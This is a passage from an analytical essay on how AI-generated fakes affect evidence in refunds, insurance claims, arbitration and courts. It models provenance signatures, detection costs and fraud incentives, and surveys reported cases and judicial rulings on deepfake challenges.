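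Dates limit some of these tricks, since a claimant who photographs a screen in December will get a December date. But a buyer who receives a product on Monday can photograph a fake crack that day, and the date will look right. Many signing cameras do not supply a trusted date, according to SoftwareSeni's *C2PA Adoption in 2026 Hardware Platforms and Verification Reality*.

Genuine photos can also lose their provenance records. Screenshots don't carry the record over, and WhatsApp removes it by default. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) suggests pairing the record with an invisible watermark, which can survive copying and lead back to a stored version of the record. An opponent can exploit a missing record. Young and colleagues describe someone running a real image through a generator to get a near-copy, then using a detector's correct finding that the copy is AI-generated to cast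 doubt on the original. They regard a signature on the original as the only trustworthy protection against such claims.

### When a missing signature becomes evidence

If nearly every genuine recording had a signature, one without it would look suspicious. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, put this into a formula. Let π be the share of recordings that are fake and c the share of genuine ones that carry a signature. A detector catches a share s of fakes and wrongly flags a share f of genuine recordings. For an unsigned recording that passes the detector,

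Pr(genuine) = (1 − π)(1 − c)(1 − f) / [(1 − π)(1 − c)(1 − f) + π(1 − s)]

Suppose 30% of recordings are fake, and a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings. If nobody signs recordings, one that passes the detector is 96% likely to be genuine. If nine in ten genuine recordings are signed, an unsigned one that passes is only 69% likely to be genuine. With a detector that catches 70% of fakes, these figures are 88% and about 42%.

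The formula describes voters judging political recordings, but it applies equally to a judge. Without a detector, a missing signature simply multiplies the odds that a recording is genuine by 1 − c, where c is the share of genuine recordings that carry a signature. In the $100,000 dispute with 20 fakes in every 100 recordings, suppose 72 of the 80 genuine recordings are signed. The unsigned recordings are then the other 8 and the 20 fakes, so an unsigned recording has a 29% chance of being genuine.

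| Share of genuine recordings with a signature | Chance that an unsigned recording is genuine | p with an unsigned recording | Midpoint settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 0.74 | $74,000 |
| 5% | 79% | 0.73 | $73,300 |
| 50% | 67% | 0.63 | $63,300 |
| 90% | 29% | 0.33 | $32,900 |
| 99% | 4% | 0.13 | Probably nothing |

If forgers cannot obtain signatures, a claimant with a signed recording settles for $90,000 in every row that includes signed recordings. If half of the forgers could obtain a signature by photographing a screen, a signed recording in the 90% row would be 88% likely to be genuine, and an unsigned one 44%.

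People who work on provenance disagree about the suspicion that falls on unsigned items. Young and colleagues want the industry to keep it from discrediting legitimate media, and *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* holds that a missing record leaves the origin unresolved. Darapaneni and colleagues think provenance depends on this suspicion because it gives honest people a reason to sign. Much of the disagreement is about coverage, the share of genuine recordings that are signed. A judge who ignores a missing signature makes a tiny error when coverage is 5% and a large one when it is 90%.

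Coverage was still low in 2026, according to Darapaneni and colleagues. SoftwareSeni lists signing products from Leica, Nikon, Canon, Fujifilm and Panasonic, but Pfefferkorn (2025), in *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact*, thought the cameras so expensive that mainly professionals used them. Samsung's Galaxy S25 phone signs only photos made or edited with generative AI. Google announced signed video for the Pixel 8, 9 and 10 in May 2026 (Jetstream, *Google Pixel 8, 9, and 10 to Add C2PA Content Credentials*, 2026). Apple's mode arrived in September and covers only photos. Neither company's feature would help a plaintiff with an audio recording of a threatening phone call.

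To authenticate body camera footage, police departments have mostly relied on their storage systems' logs, which record who uploads, opens and copies each video. There seems to be no published count of how many body cameras digitally sign footage as they film.

### Old phones and informal records

An average signing rate of 90% can be far off for a particular person. Suppose nine in ten people, honest or not, own phones that sign everything, and the rest own older phones that sign nothing. The 8 unsigned genuine recordings then all come from people with old phones. A judge who cannot tell who owns which phone will put the chance that an unsigned recording is genuine at 29%, and its owner will settle for $32,900.

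Now suppose the phone company's records show which handset each claimant was using. Of the 20 forgers, 18 own signing phones and cannot explain why their recordings have no signature. Only 2 own old phones, so 8 of the 10 unsigned recordings from old phones are genuine. The chance that such a recording is genuine returns to 80%, and the settlement returns to $74,000. It is therefore fair to infer forgery from a missing signature only when the fact-finder knows whether the device could have signed the recording and whether its owner had to switch the feature on. An unsigned photo straight from a Pixel 10 is more suspicious than one from an iPhone 18 Pro, whose owner may never have used the optional signing mode.

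Informal records raise the same difficulty. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that Daniel Capra has proposed a list of facts that could count as evidence of fakery under draft Rule 901(c), including missing metadata, the absence of the original file and gaps in custody. A tenant who has only a screenshot of the landlord's message, taken on a phone that later broke, could face all three objections. Wealthier people tend to keep better files, so a judge who applied the list without asking why something was missing would put more of the burden of authentication on poorer litigants.

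### Contracts written with proof in mind

People who sign a contract can decide in advance what will count as proof. Sanchirico and Triantis (2004), in *Evidence Arbitrage* (final version published in 2008 as *Evidentiary Arbitrage*), argue that parties care more about giving each other good incentives at low cost than about whether a court can verify the facts, and may accept some fabrication as a result. Economists used to assume that parties would write terms only about facts a court could verify.

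In their example, a buyer may end up with no, low, medium or high evidence that the seller broke the contract. Presenting each level of real evidence costs $1, and faking an extra level costs $2. Under a graduated contract, the seller pays just under $2 per level, so faking a level loses money and buyers present exactly what they have. Under a threshold contract, the seller pays just under $5 for high evidence and nothing otherwise. A buyer with medium evidence then spends $2 presenting it and $2 faking the last level, and makes nearly $1. A buyer with low evidence would have to spend $5 to reach the threshold, which is more than the seller would pay.

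| Buyer's real evidence | Chance if the seller performs | Chance if the seller breaches | Graduated contract: award (buyer's cost) | Threshold contract: award (buyer's cost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 50% | $0 ($0) | $0 ($0) |
| Low | 15.5% | 20% | $2 ($1) | $0 ($0) |
| Medium | 2% | 20% | $4 ($2) | $5 ($4) |
| High | 1% | 10% | $6 ($3) | $5 ($3) |

(The 2004 draft prints the two sets of chances the wrong way round, but its calculations use them as shown here.)

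Breaching raises the seller's expected payment by $1.35 under either contract, so the incentive to perform is the same. But if one seller in ten breaches, the buyer spends an average of about 29 cents on evidence under the graduated contract and 21 cents under the threshold contract. The saving comes from low evidence, which turns up almost as often when the seller has performed as when the seller has breached, so arguing about it costs money and barely affects the seller's behaviour. Moving the payments to cases of medium and high evidence is the "arbitrage" of the title, and it is worth doing despite the fakes.

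The argument works only if faking evidence costs more than honest proof. The award must be more than a buyer with medium evidence spends to reach the threshold, but no more than a buyer with low evidence would have to spend. If a fake level costs $2, any award between $4 and $5 works. If it costs $1.10, the award must fall between $3.10 and $3.20, and the seller's incentive drops to about 86 cents. If a fake level costs $1, the same as a real one, every buyer has to spend $3 to reach the threshold, so no award can separate them.

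In the paper's general model, parties can create incentives even when fake and real evidence cost the same, but only because every buyer then breaks even at every level of evidence and the model lets the contract choose which level the buyer presents. Real buyers would have no reason to follow that choice. Once fakes are nearly free, parties who want to create incentives cheaply have to make payment depend on facts that remain expensive to fake.

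Parties to a contract can name an independent record-keeper. A supply contract could make an inspector's count of items broken on delivery final, so a buyer would have to bribe the inspector to inflate it. If 2% of contracts led to a $15,000 fight over authentication, and avoiding that fight were the only benefit, the inspector would be worth at most $300 per contract. Logs that outsiders already keep, such as a courier's delivery scans or a bank's payment records, cost the parties much less.

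When a contract fixes damages in advance, neither side has to prove the size of the loss. A buyer who lost $20,000 through late delivery could claim $100,000 with fake invoices, but the invoices are useless if the contract sets damages for lateness at $25,000. The buyer could still fake the lateness to collect the $25,000, so the clause works best alongside a courier's log. American courts refuse to enforce fixed damages far above any plausible loss, so parties cannot set a huge sum to frighten each other into performing.

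The wording of the obligation also affects how easily evidence can be fabricated. Sanchirico and Triantis note that parties often promise "reasonable" performance even though this invites fabricated evidence, and their model explains why that can be sensible. It is less sensible when either side can generate a file of supporting photographs in an afternoon. A food supplier might instead promise to keep a lorry below 5 degrees, as measured by a logger that sends its readings to an outside company. But the supplier then has less reason to prevent problems the logger doesn't measure, such as crushed boxes.

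### Who keeps the records

These arrangements favour whoever holds the records. Brinsa expects courts to depend increasingly on a file's history, which "usually belongs to someone". In a dispute over unpaid overtime, the employer has the door logs and the worker may have a few photos of a timesheet. People injured by strangers have no contract that could name a record-keeper.

Signed capture on ordinary phones could reduce the imbalance, since it gives individuals a record that no institution controls day to day. Gregory's organisation, WITNESS, and its partners began building such tools about fifteen years ago, partly because people were dismissing real footage from places like Syria as fake. But The Next Web's *Apple’s iPhone 18 Pro has variable aperture* gives the phone's starting price as $1,199 and reports that users in the European Union could not capture reference images at launch.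 Owners also depend on the manufacturer. Gregory explains that Apple can revoke every reference image from a camera if its photos drift too far from what Apple expects of its sensors, and that the AI model behind this judgment is private. An honest claimant could lose a key photograph without being able to question the reason.

A missing record can also count against an institution, often more strongly than against an individual, because institutions are supposed to keep records. If a firm accidentally loses 1% of its door logs and deliberately deletes half of those that would hurt it, the harmful logs are about 50 times as likely to be missing as the others. A fact-finder who starts from even odds should then be 98% sure that a missing log would have hurt the firm. American federal courts are more cautious, and let jurors presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the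 party that lost them meant to deprive the other side of them.

A contract can avoid that difficulty by requiring the firm to send both sides a signed copy of each entry as it is made, or by providing that a missing entry counts against whoever should have kept it. Large companies can insist on such clauses when they deal with each other, but workers and tenants usually sign a standard form that the other side's lawyers wrote.

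## Refunds, insurance claims and arbitration

Most people who rely on a photograph in a dispute send it to a shop, a bank, an insurer or a platform such as Airbnb rather than to a judge, and an employee or a program reviews it in a few minutes. These disputes are too small to justify a $15,000 expert. In commercial arbitration, a private alternative to court that businesses often write into their contracts, the parties can afford experts but may be unable to get the devices and files the experts need.

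### A photograph and a default

A buyer who wants a refund for a damaged item usually uploads a photo. If the item is cheap, many sellers give a refund and let the buyer keep the item. Practical Ecommerce, a trade publication, explains that shipping, handling and inspecting the return would cost more than the goods are worth. It adds that sellers who do this assume the photo shows the actual product.

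A buyer who paid by card can also ask the bank to reverse the payment, which is called a chargeback. The seller can contest it with evidence such as a delivery record, but a seller who does nothing loses. If answering takes $20 of staff time on a $60 sale, it is worth doing only when the seller expects to win more than a third of the time. Chargebacks limit how strict a seller can be, because a buyer who fails to get a refund can send the same photo to the bank. (Card networks generally expect a buyer who complains about defective goods to have returned them or tried to.)

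An insurance claimant formally bears the burden of showing a loss that the policy covers. In practice, an insurer may pay a small car claim based on a few photos and a repair estimate, because an inspection would cost too much. Davison (2026) writes in *A new fraud threat for insurers* that insurers build some fraud into their prices and focus on preventing the biggest cases, to avoid alienating customers they trust.

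### When a $15 check pays

Suppose a buyer sends a photo of a torn sheet and asks for a $60 refund, and a proper look at the claim costs the seller $15 in staff time. The check saves $60 only if the photo is fake and the employee notices. If x is the suspected share of fakes and d the chance of catching one, the check pays when

x × d × $60  >  $15,  or  x × d  >  25%

Having an employee who catches 80% of fakes check the photos is worth the money only if more than 31% of claims are fake. If the employee catches only 65%, as untrained viewers did in the study of synthetic legal evidence, the threshold rises to 38%. Below the threshold, the seller does better to pay claims without checking, even if it knows that some of the photos are fake.

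A seller who thinks fakes have become common can also ask everyone who claims a refund to return the goods. Suppose a return costs the seller $15 in postage and handling, and anyone with a fake photo drops the claim because an undamaged sheet would give them away. Another option is to run cheap software on every photo and have staff check only the ones it flags. The table's figures for this option are based on the results of Gemini 3.8 Flash on images from the internet, where it caught 60% of fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6% of genuine photos.

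| Seller's policy on $60 claims | Cost per 100 claims, 5 of them fake | Cost per 100 claims, 40 of them fake |
|---|---|---|
| Pay without checking | $300 | $2,400 |
| Staff check every claim | $1,560 | $1,980 |
| Software first, staff check what it flags | $224 | $1,622 |
| Require the goods back | $1,425 | $900 |

(The costs are fakes paid plus checking or return costs. They leave out genuine refunds and treat the software as free, and they assume that staff catch 80% of the fakes they look at and reject no genuine claims.)

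Having software check claims, followed by staff, is the cheapest policy when between about 1.2% and roughly 27% of claims are fake. Above that, requiring returns costs less. Checking every claim is never the cheapest policy. Better fakes would narrow the range in which using software first is cheapest, since the software helps only if it can still spot them.

In the table, the seller bears the return costs, but a seller can shift them to honest customers by making buyers pay the postage. Some of those customers will decide that $60 isn't worth a trip to the post office, and the seller keeps their money. Tightening the rules can therefore be profitable even when nobody is faking anything, though a shop that wants repeat business has a reason not to make returns this hard.

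On a marketplace, the platform often decides the claim while an independent seller pays the refund. The platform loses money on a $15 check that saves the seller $60, unless unhappy sellers would otherwise leave. If each wrongful refund costs the platform only $6 in lost goodwill, the check would not be worthwhile even if every claim were fake.

### Fakes from buyers, sellers and hosts

Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg, brands are battling a surge* (2026) describes how Scott Tannen, who runs the bedding company Boll & Branch, spotted a suspicious claim for torn sheets. The rip did not look like fraying cotton, and one of the photos carried an AI watermark. A search of recent complaints found a handful of other images that appeared AI-generated.

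Buyers in several countries have reportedly used AI-made photos to claim refunds. 肖's *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？* (2026), published in *Workers' Daily*, describes buyers in China using AI photos of damage to get refunds without returning the goods, some of them in bulk. Making the picture costs almost nothing, while the seller has to gather proof and wait for the platform's review, and some small sellers struggle to defend themselves. OECD's *AI-Generated Images Enable Sophisticated Refund Fraud on Vinted and E-Commerce Platforms* (2026), a machine-written summary of news reports, lists fake damage photos on Vinted, Amazon and the French retailer Fnac. Clark's *AI Food Fraud* (2026) describes British restaurants receiving AI-made complaint photos from people seeking refunds or free meals. A restaurant cannot ask for the meal back, so it has little evidence beyond the photo and the customer's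 history.

Sellers and hosts have the same tools. In 2025, an Airbnb host in New York claimed more than $16,000 for damage to a flat that a London-based academic had left early. PetaPixel's *Airbnb Host Allegedly Edited Images to Make False Damages Claim Against Guest* (2025), which summarises a *Guardian* report, says Airbnb told the guest to pay $7,082. The guest appealed, pointing out that cracks in a coffee table differed between two photos and offering sworn testimony from an eyewitness to the checkout. According to VICE's *Airbnb Host Accused of Using AI to Fake $16K in Damage*, Airbnb backed down five days after the newspaper began asking questions. It offered the guest $670, then $1,140, and finally the full cost of the stay, about $5,700. It also warned the host and opened an internal review.

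Nobody established that the host had used AI, or had altered the photos at all, and a refund made under press attention does not settle the matter. Diamantis and colleagues expect witnesses to supply the proof that recordings no longer can, but by the guest's account, the platform ignored one here. Witnesses can help only if whoever decides the dispute has time to hear them.

In a second Airbnb case, an Australian host claimed A$1,700 (about US$1,200) and sent a photo of an overflowing toilet in a room several inches deep in water. Walker (2026), in *Airbnb Host Tries To Scam Guest With An AI-Created Image*, reports that the guest posted the photo on Reddit, where other users found Google's invisible AI watermark, SynthID, and pointed out that the water would have run into the rest of the house. The guest wrote the next day that the claim had failed. The account rests on the guest's own posts.

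The fakes of the sheets and the toilet were both clumsy and watermarked. A more careful person would have used a generator that adds no watermark and asked for a small, ordinary tear, and that claim would probably never have reached the news. Reported cases show that people try this, but are poor evidence of how often it works.

The available figures don't help much either, and most come from companies with a commercial interest. Forter, which sells fraud detection, reported a 15% rise in AI-doctored refund claims (Gülen, 2025, *Retailers struggle to spot AI-doctored images in refund requests*). To use the table, a seller would need to know whether fakes are one claim in a hundred or one in five, and can't work that out from a growth rate. Another vendor, Ravelin, surveyed 6,200 shoppers and found that 65% thought AI had made false refund claims easier, which measures opinion rather than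 fraud.

### How sellers and platforms have responded

Chinese platforms and regulators have responded to the wave of refund-without-return claims with stricter policies, technical countermeasures and legal action, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Images Used for E-Commerce Refund Fraud in China* (2025). A later summary, OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Images Used in E-Commerce Refund Fraud in China* (2026), reports that the authorities have also launched AI tools to detect the fakes. Punishment can be severe for the sums involved. A reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *Using AI-Generated Images to Get Refunds* (2025) mentions eight days' detention for a refund of 195 yuan ($27). Few police forces would pursue a $27 fraud that far, and another commenter doubted that American police would.

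Requiring customers to return goods prevents refund fraud only if the shop checks what comes back. Tech Times UK's *Woman Pays £750 for iPhone From Currys* (2026) reports on an investigation by the BBC programme *Watchdog*, in which customers of the electronics chain Currys had received dummy phones, bags of rice and a used laptop instead of what they ordered. Currys disputed refunds, and the complaints raised questions about how it checks returned goods. No AI was involved. But if a thief returns a dummy phone and the shop resells it unopened, the next customer bears the loss and has to prove that a sealed box contained the wrong thing, usually with a photo or video that anyone could now fake.

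Live video is harder to fake than a photo because an employee can ask the buyer to turn the sheet over, pull at the tear or hold it beside the packing slip, and the buyer cannot prepare for every request. The call takes staff time, so the same 25% test applies to it as to any other $15 check.

Account history makes that test easier to pass. Suppose 5 claims in 100 are fake, and 4 of those 5 are among 10 claims from people who have asked for several refunds that month. Checking those 10 costs $150 and, at 80% detection, saves $192. Checking the other 90 would cost $1,350 and save $48. The gain is modest, and 6 of the 10 suspect claims come from honest customers who were unlucky or buy a lot. New customers have no history to judge them by, and a determined cheat can open new accounts.

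### What insurers have counted

British insurers detected 93,900 fraudulent claims worth £1.34 billion in 2025, according to Association of British Insurers figures reported in *Insurance fraud hits £1.34bn as criminals target bigger payouts* (Hughes, 2026). There were 2.7% fewer of these claims than in 2024, but their total value rose by 14%. The average claim was worth £14,300, and more than half were motor insurance claims.

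The 2.7% fall to 93,900 fraudulent claims is too small to mean much, because the ABI has revised its counts by more than that. Its 2023 figure was 84,400 in *Allianz turns to AI to tackle huge spike in insurance fraud* (Garlick, 2025) but 88,100 in the ABI's later release, *Fraudulent insurance claims continue to top £1 billion*. That release also reported over 98,400 claims for 2024, whereas the 2.7% fall implies about 96,500.

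These totals cover every kind of fraud that insurers caught, and there seems to be no industry-wide count of claims backed by manipulated images. The average could have risen because of how insurers choose which claims to check. If a check costs £100 and always detects fraud, it is worth running on a £14,300 claim when the chance of fraud exceeds 0.7%, but on a £500 claim only when it exceeds 20%. Insurers who chose claims this way would catch large frauds and miss small fakes, so their figures would look much the same whether small fakes were common or rare.

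Aviva (2026), one of the largest British insurers, found more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025. It reports that a growing number involve AI-generated images or manipulated documents, especially in motor insurance, but gives no count. It also finds that fraudsters are moving from staging collisions to exaggerating damage and repair costs. Easy image editing would encourage this change, although Aviva mentions cost pressures as the excuse people give.

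Exaggerated claims are easier to deter than invented ones because Aviva rejects the entire claim when it finds fraud in part of it. Someone with £3,000 of real damage who adds £1,000 of false damage risks £3,000 to gain £1,000, so the lie is unprofitable if the chance of detection is above 25%. Rejection does little to deter someone who invents a whole claim, because they have no valid claim to lose, just as dismissal does little to deter a litigant with a worthless case.

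The best evidence on how many people would do either comes from a survey of 1,000 American consumers by Verisk (2026), which sells anti-fraud software to insurers. In it, 36% said they might well touch up a photo or document slightly to help a claim, against the insurer's rules. Only 15% found it acceptable to exaggerate the damage, and 13% to create a photo of damage that never happened. So conscience appears to keep most people from inventing damage, at least judging by what they tell a survey. But if 13% of claimants did invent it, that would easily be enough to lower a photo's value as evidence. In the running example, a fabrication rate of 10% cuts a recording's likelihood ratio from 9 to 4.8.

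Verisk also surveyed 300 managers at American insurers and claims administrators. Nearly all had seen manipulated documents, 66% thought such fraud often went undetected, and only 32% were very confident of spotting deepfakes. Over the next three to five years, 45% expected claimants to face stricter demands for proof and 35% expected higher premiums.

Honest claimants would be worse off in both cases, and they may also be disbelieved more often. Sarah Durkin, who directs investigations at the British loss adjuster Woodgate & Clark, worries that people are already dismissing genuine claim footage as AI-generated (O'Hanlon, 2026, *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked*).

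### High stakes and limited access

In arbitration, the cost of checking evidence hardly matters. Suppose $10 million depends on whether a manager approved a contract change by email, and a fake email would raise the claimant's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.9. The fake adds $4 million to the claimant's expected award. If forensic work costs $100,000, it is worth the expense to the opponent whenever the suspected probability that the email is fake, multiplied by the chance of detecting a fake, exceeds 2.5%.

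The harder part is getting the original files to examine, and often the only way to challenge a good fake is an order for the files or drives. Alvarez & Marsal's *Deepfakes In Litigation* (2025), written by a forensic consultant, claims that a language model can help forge a convincing email from someone in ten minutes. The supposed sender will have no copy in the sent folder, but its absence proves nothing if the company deletes old email after three years. The consultancy also made three Word documents that appeared to date from April 2018, using a chatbot, a script that changed the date, and a laptop with its clock set back. All three looked right on the surface but left traces in their internal structure. Experts want the original file because a printout or scan would lose those traces. The examiners knew the answers in advance, so the exercise does not give a detection rate.

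Arbitrators can order the parties to produce evidence that could expose a fake, and can infer that the evidence would have hurt a party that refuses. Their power over outsiders is weak, though a telephone company's logs or an email provider's records may be the proof needed. In the United States, arbitrators can summon an outsider to bring documents to a hearing, but several federal appeals courts do not let them order the documents beforehand, and only a court can enforce the summons.

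Suppose experts catch 80% of fakes when they have the devices and 20% when they have only copies. Suppose too that a claim is worth $5 million without forged evidence and $9 million with it, and that a tribunal rejects the whole claim if it catches the forgery. Forgery is then unprofitable on average if the chance of detection is above about 44%, so access to the devices would be enough to remove the incentive to forge.

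### What a tribunal can do about a suspected fake

Arbitrators are rarely bound by a court's rules of evidence. *Navigating Deepfakes in Litigation, Arbitration, and Mediation* (Ferraro, Avsec and colleagues, 2026) explains that the parties' contract usually selects procedural rules, most of which leave admissibility and weight to the tribunal. *Deepfakes in International Arbitration* (Aceris Law, 2026) describes the usual practice: tribunals initially presume that evidence is authentic, and the burden passes to the party relying on it once the other side challenges it. This resembles the two-step rule with an easy first step, under which a bare denial can cost an honest proponent $15,000 or more. Aceris Law therefore recommends that challengers identify concrete grounds, such as inconsistent metadata or gaps in custody, before the burden moves.

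In *EDF v. Romania* (2009), the arbitral tribunal refused to admit an audio tape because nobody had established its authenticity. Aceris Law knows of no publicly reported international case with a proven deepfake video. Most commercial arbitrations are confidential, so this absence is weaker evidence that deepfakes are rare than the similar absence from published court judgments.

Arbitration bodies have begun to issue guidance on AI:

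- The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center forbids using AI to falsify evidence. Its guidelines let a tribunal strike the item from the record, draw adverse inferences and make the offender bear more of the costs.
- The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators asks parties to disclose their use of AI, recommends detection tools and supplies a model agreement in which the parties promise not to fabricate evidence.
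- The American Arbitration Association's standards require arbitrators and advocates to check AI output against trusted sources. They are aimed mainly at AI errors, and a deliberate forger will not be troubled by them.

Much of this binds only parties who adopt it, so Ferraro and colleagues suggest writing a "deepfake clause" into the contract or the tribunal's first procedural order. The clause could send disputed files to an outside examiner or copy the two-step rule. Parties could also agree to hand over the original of any image they have touched up. It is best to agree before anyone knows who will want to rely on a recording. A tribunal can still appoint its own forensic expert later.

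If a tribunal misses a fabricated document, its award will probably stand. American courts can overturn an award obtained by fraud, but the loser generally has three months to ask and must show that reasonable diligence would not have uncovered the fraud earlier. An arbitrator's honest mistake about whether an email is genuine is not a ground for appeal. A party that suspects fabrication therefore has to pay for forensic work before the award, when it is least sure the work is needed.

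Mediation, in which a neutral person helps the parties negotiate, offers even less protection. Ferraro and colleagues imagine an employee who privately shows the mediator a fake video of the employer's misconduct. The employer feels pressure to settle even though it has not had the file tested. The International Bar Association's guidelines on AI in mediation do not address fabricated evidence.

### Who bears the loss

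| Setting | Who decides | Who pays if a fake succeeds | Who pays if genuine evidence fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund from a shop | The shop | The shop, and its customers through prices | The buyer |
| Refund on a marketplace | The platform | Usually the seller | The buyer |
| Host's damage claim | The platform | The guest | The host |
| Card chargeback | The banks and the card network | Whichever side is honest | Whichever side is honest |
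| Insurance claim | The insurer | The insurer, and other customers through premiums | The claimant |
| Arbitration | The tribunal | The opponent | The proponent |

A shop or insurer loses money when it believes fake evidence and saves money when it rejects a genuine claim, so if fakes spread, it has an incentive to become too suspicious. A platform deciding between two of its users loses little from either mistake and has an incentive to decide cheaply. Arbitrators have no stake in the result, but they depend on the parties for evidence and, often, for future appointments.

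Outside review can correct a firm's bias if it costs the customer little. In Britain, a policyholder can take a rejected claim to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free, while the insurer usually pays a fee of several hundred pounds even if it wins. An insurer that refuses a £300 claim because the photo looks odd may therefore spend more defending the refusal than paying the claim, which protects people with small claims equally whether their losses are real or faked.

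## Whether courts are coming to distrust digital evidence

Unlike shops and insurers, judges and jurors save no money by rejecting a genuine photograph, but in most lawsuits one side benefits if they doubt a recording. People who expect recordings to lose their value as proof predict that courts will come to distrust digital evidence in general, real or fake. There are now enough rulings to partly test that prediction.

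### The liar's dividend

In 2019, the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron pointed out that once the public knows convincing deepfakes exist, someone caught on a real recording can call it fake, and some listeners will believe the claim. They called this advantage the liar's dividend. It grows as people learn more about deepfakes, so warning the public about them also helps liars.

A litigant can benefit from the liar's dividend without persuading anyone that the evidence is fake. Dashti (2026), in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, notes that a claim of fakery can delay a case or force the parties into an expensive dispute between experts. The $15,000 that a baseless denial can add to a plaintiff's trial costs gives the defendant this kind of advantage.

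Claiming that a recording is fake costs a defendant almost nothing and can lower the settlement. In the $100,000 dispute, the defendant saves $16,000 if their lawyer persuades the fact-finder that a fifth of recordings are fake, and $40,000 if the lawyer gets the fact-finder to ignore the recording altogether.

If a fifth of recordings really are fake, though, the lower settlement is correct, and the fact-finder has only made the adjustment that the law professor Ed Cheng expects. Distrust is excessive only when fact-finders doubt recordings more than the true share of fakes justifies. Nobody has measured that share, so court records can show whether judges have become more doubtful but not whether their doubt is excessive.

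### Claims of fakery without proof

Mitchell collected several early cases in which a party questioned a recording without showing that it was fake. Daniel Capra added more recent ones in an April 2026 memo for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules.

| Case | Item | Claim | What the judge required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Reffitt* (2022) | Video of the defendant at the US Capitol riot | AI might have altered it | Nothing | Judge let the defence question a witness about it |
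| *Huang v. Tesla* (2023) | Video of Elon Musk discussing Autopilot's safety | Musk's fame makes him a target for fakes | A reason other than fame | Judge rebuked Tesla |
| *United States v. Khalilian* | Recording of threats | The voice could be a deepfake | A witness who knew the defendant's voice | Judge leaned towards admitting it |
| *R. v. Medow* (Ontario, 2025) | Police body camera and patrol car footage | Police faked it to frame the accused | Some evidence of manipulation | Judge rejected the claim |
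| *DeMissie v. Ford* (Nevada, 2026) | Police and casino footage of a scuffle | A 2.44-second jolt shows that someone inserted fake speech | Proof that tampering was more likely than not | Judge rejected the claim |
| *United States v. Martinez* (California, 2026) | Wiretap recordings | AI produced or altered some of them | Ordinary proof that the wiretap system was accurate | Judge refused to let the defence inspect the equipment |
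| *Burnley v. Valentin* (Virginia, 2026) | Recording of a phone call | The voice is a deepfake | A witness who knew the defendant's voice | Judge accepted the recording |
| *State v. Amyda* (Iowa, 2026) | Video of a sexual assault, which the victim received | Deepfakes are now convincing | Evidence about this particular video | Court upheld its admission |
| *Matter of M.S.* (New York, 2026) | Videos of alleged abuse, from a hacker's computer | Someone could have altered them | A witness or expert able to vouch for them | Court excluded them |

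Only the New York court excluded a recording. Most of the others did not accept the existence of deepfakes as a reason to doubt a particular piece of evidence. The judge in *Huang* worried that famous people would "hide behind the potential for their recorded statements being a deepfake". Tesla settled that case in April 2024, just before trial, so no jury weighed the video.

A party that calls evidence fake can also hurt its own case. In *Valenti v. Dfinity*, which Mitchell also describes, the defence asked the judge to disqualify the plaintiff's lawyers over statements one of them had made on video. The plaintiff's side submitted a report in which an expert said the videos were deepfakes. The judge sided with the defence and took the allegation as a sign that the lawyers were protecting themselves at their clients' expense.

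The judge in *Reffitt* was more permissive. The prosecution had already put its video in evidence, without objection, when the defence lawyer asked an FBI agent whether AI might have altered it. The lawyer could offer no support for the idea, but the judge allowed the questions. The jury convicted Reffitt.

Two Ontario judges accepted that digital evidence can be faked, but neither made it harder to admit. In *Medow*, the accused was charged with impersonating and assaulting a police officer after an encounter at a traffic stop. Two police cameras recorded the whole encounter, according to CANTECH Law's *Criminal court provides significant discussion of screening electronic evidence for AI fakery* (2026). The judge accepted that deepfakes exist and are improving, but found nothing to support the claim that police had doctored the footage. In *R. v. Cheng* (2025), the judge agreed that people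 can manipulate electronic records and that courts must therefore consider carefully how much weight to give them.

*Amyda* went to a higher court than the other American cases that rejected a claim of fakery. A woman received a video of someone assaulting her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothing and the defendant's distinctive hand tattoo. Police never found the device that made the video and could not trace the file's history. The defence argued that nobody could authenticate a video without having seen the events or knowing how they were recorded, and pointed to well-publicised deepfakes.

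On 9 October 2026, the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the conviction. In *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*, Brown (2026) explains that the woman's detailed recognition was enough to authenticate the video. Iowa's rules also let a party use a copy unless there is a genuine question about the original, and the court held that speculation about AI does not raise such a question.

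Two of the rulings on voices are harder to defend. In *Burnley*, a dispute over enforcing a settlement agreement, the parties disagreed about whether the voice on a phone recording was the defendant's. After a hearing, the judge accepted the recording because a witness knew the voice. The judge in *Khalilian* had also thought such a witness would probably be enough. But as Capra objected, a good voice clone fools people who know the speaker. Diamantis and colleagues expected courts to demand more than a witness who recognizes the voice once cloning became easy, even if the rules stayed the same, but in 2026 at least one federal judge had not.

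Even a claim that fails can be expensive for the other side. In *DeMissie*, a man who had fought with casino guards alleged that the footage contained words he never spoke. The police submitted a sworn statement from the administrator of their video system, the casino's owner paid for a forensic analyst's report, and the judge watched the footage. To support his claim, the plaintiff had offered only a jolt in the video and his own belief.

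A judge can also impose that expense on an unprepared party. At the 2021 trial of Kyle Rittenhouse in Wisconsin, prosecutors wanted to enlarge part of a video on an iPad. The defence objected that the zoom function uses AI to alter the picture. The judge told the prosecutors to prove through an expert that it did not. They had no expert at hand, so the jury did not see the enlargement.

### The New York exception

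The strongest support for the prediction of general distrust is a case from New York's highest court. A county agency accused a mother of failing to protect her daughter from a partner's sexual abuse. Its only evidence of the abuse was three videos dated 2019. The FBI had found them on the computer of a man in another city, who said he had hacked into the family's security camera. He never testified. An FBI agent described finding the files and reported no signs of tampering, and a state investigator testified that the living room in the videos matched the one in the house. The mother identified her daughter and her partner from still images.

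In February 2026, the court in *Matter of M.S. (M.H.)* held four to three that this was not enough and dismissed the case. Wilson (2026) wrote for the majority that the spread of deepfakes had made matching details "a more suspect form of authentication", because most forgers start from real footage of real places. Nobody had asked the FBI agent about training in detecting altered video. The man who supplied the clips had chosen them from a longer recording and was facing prosecution.

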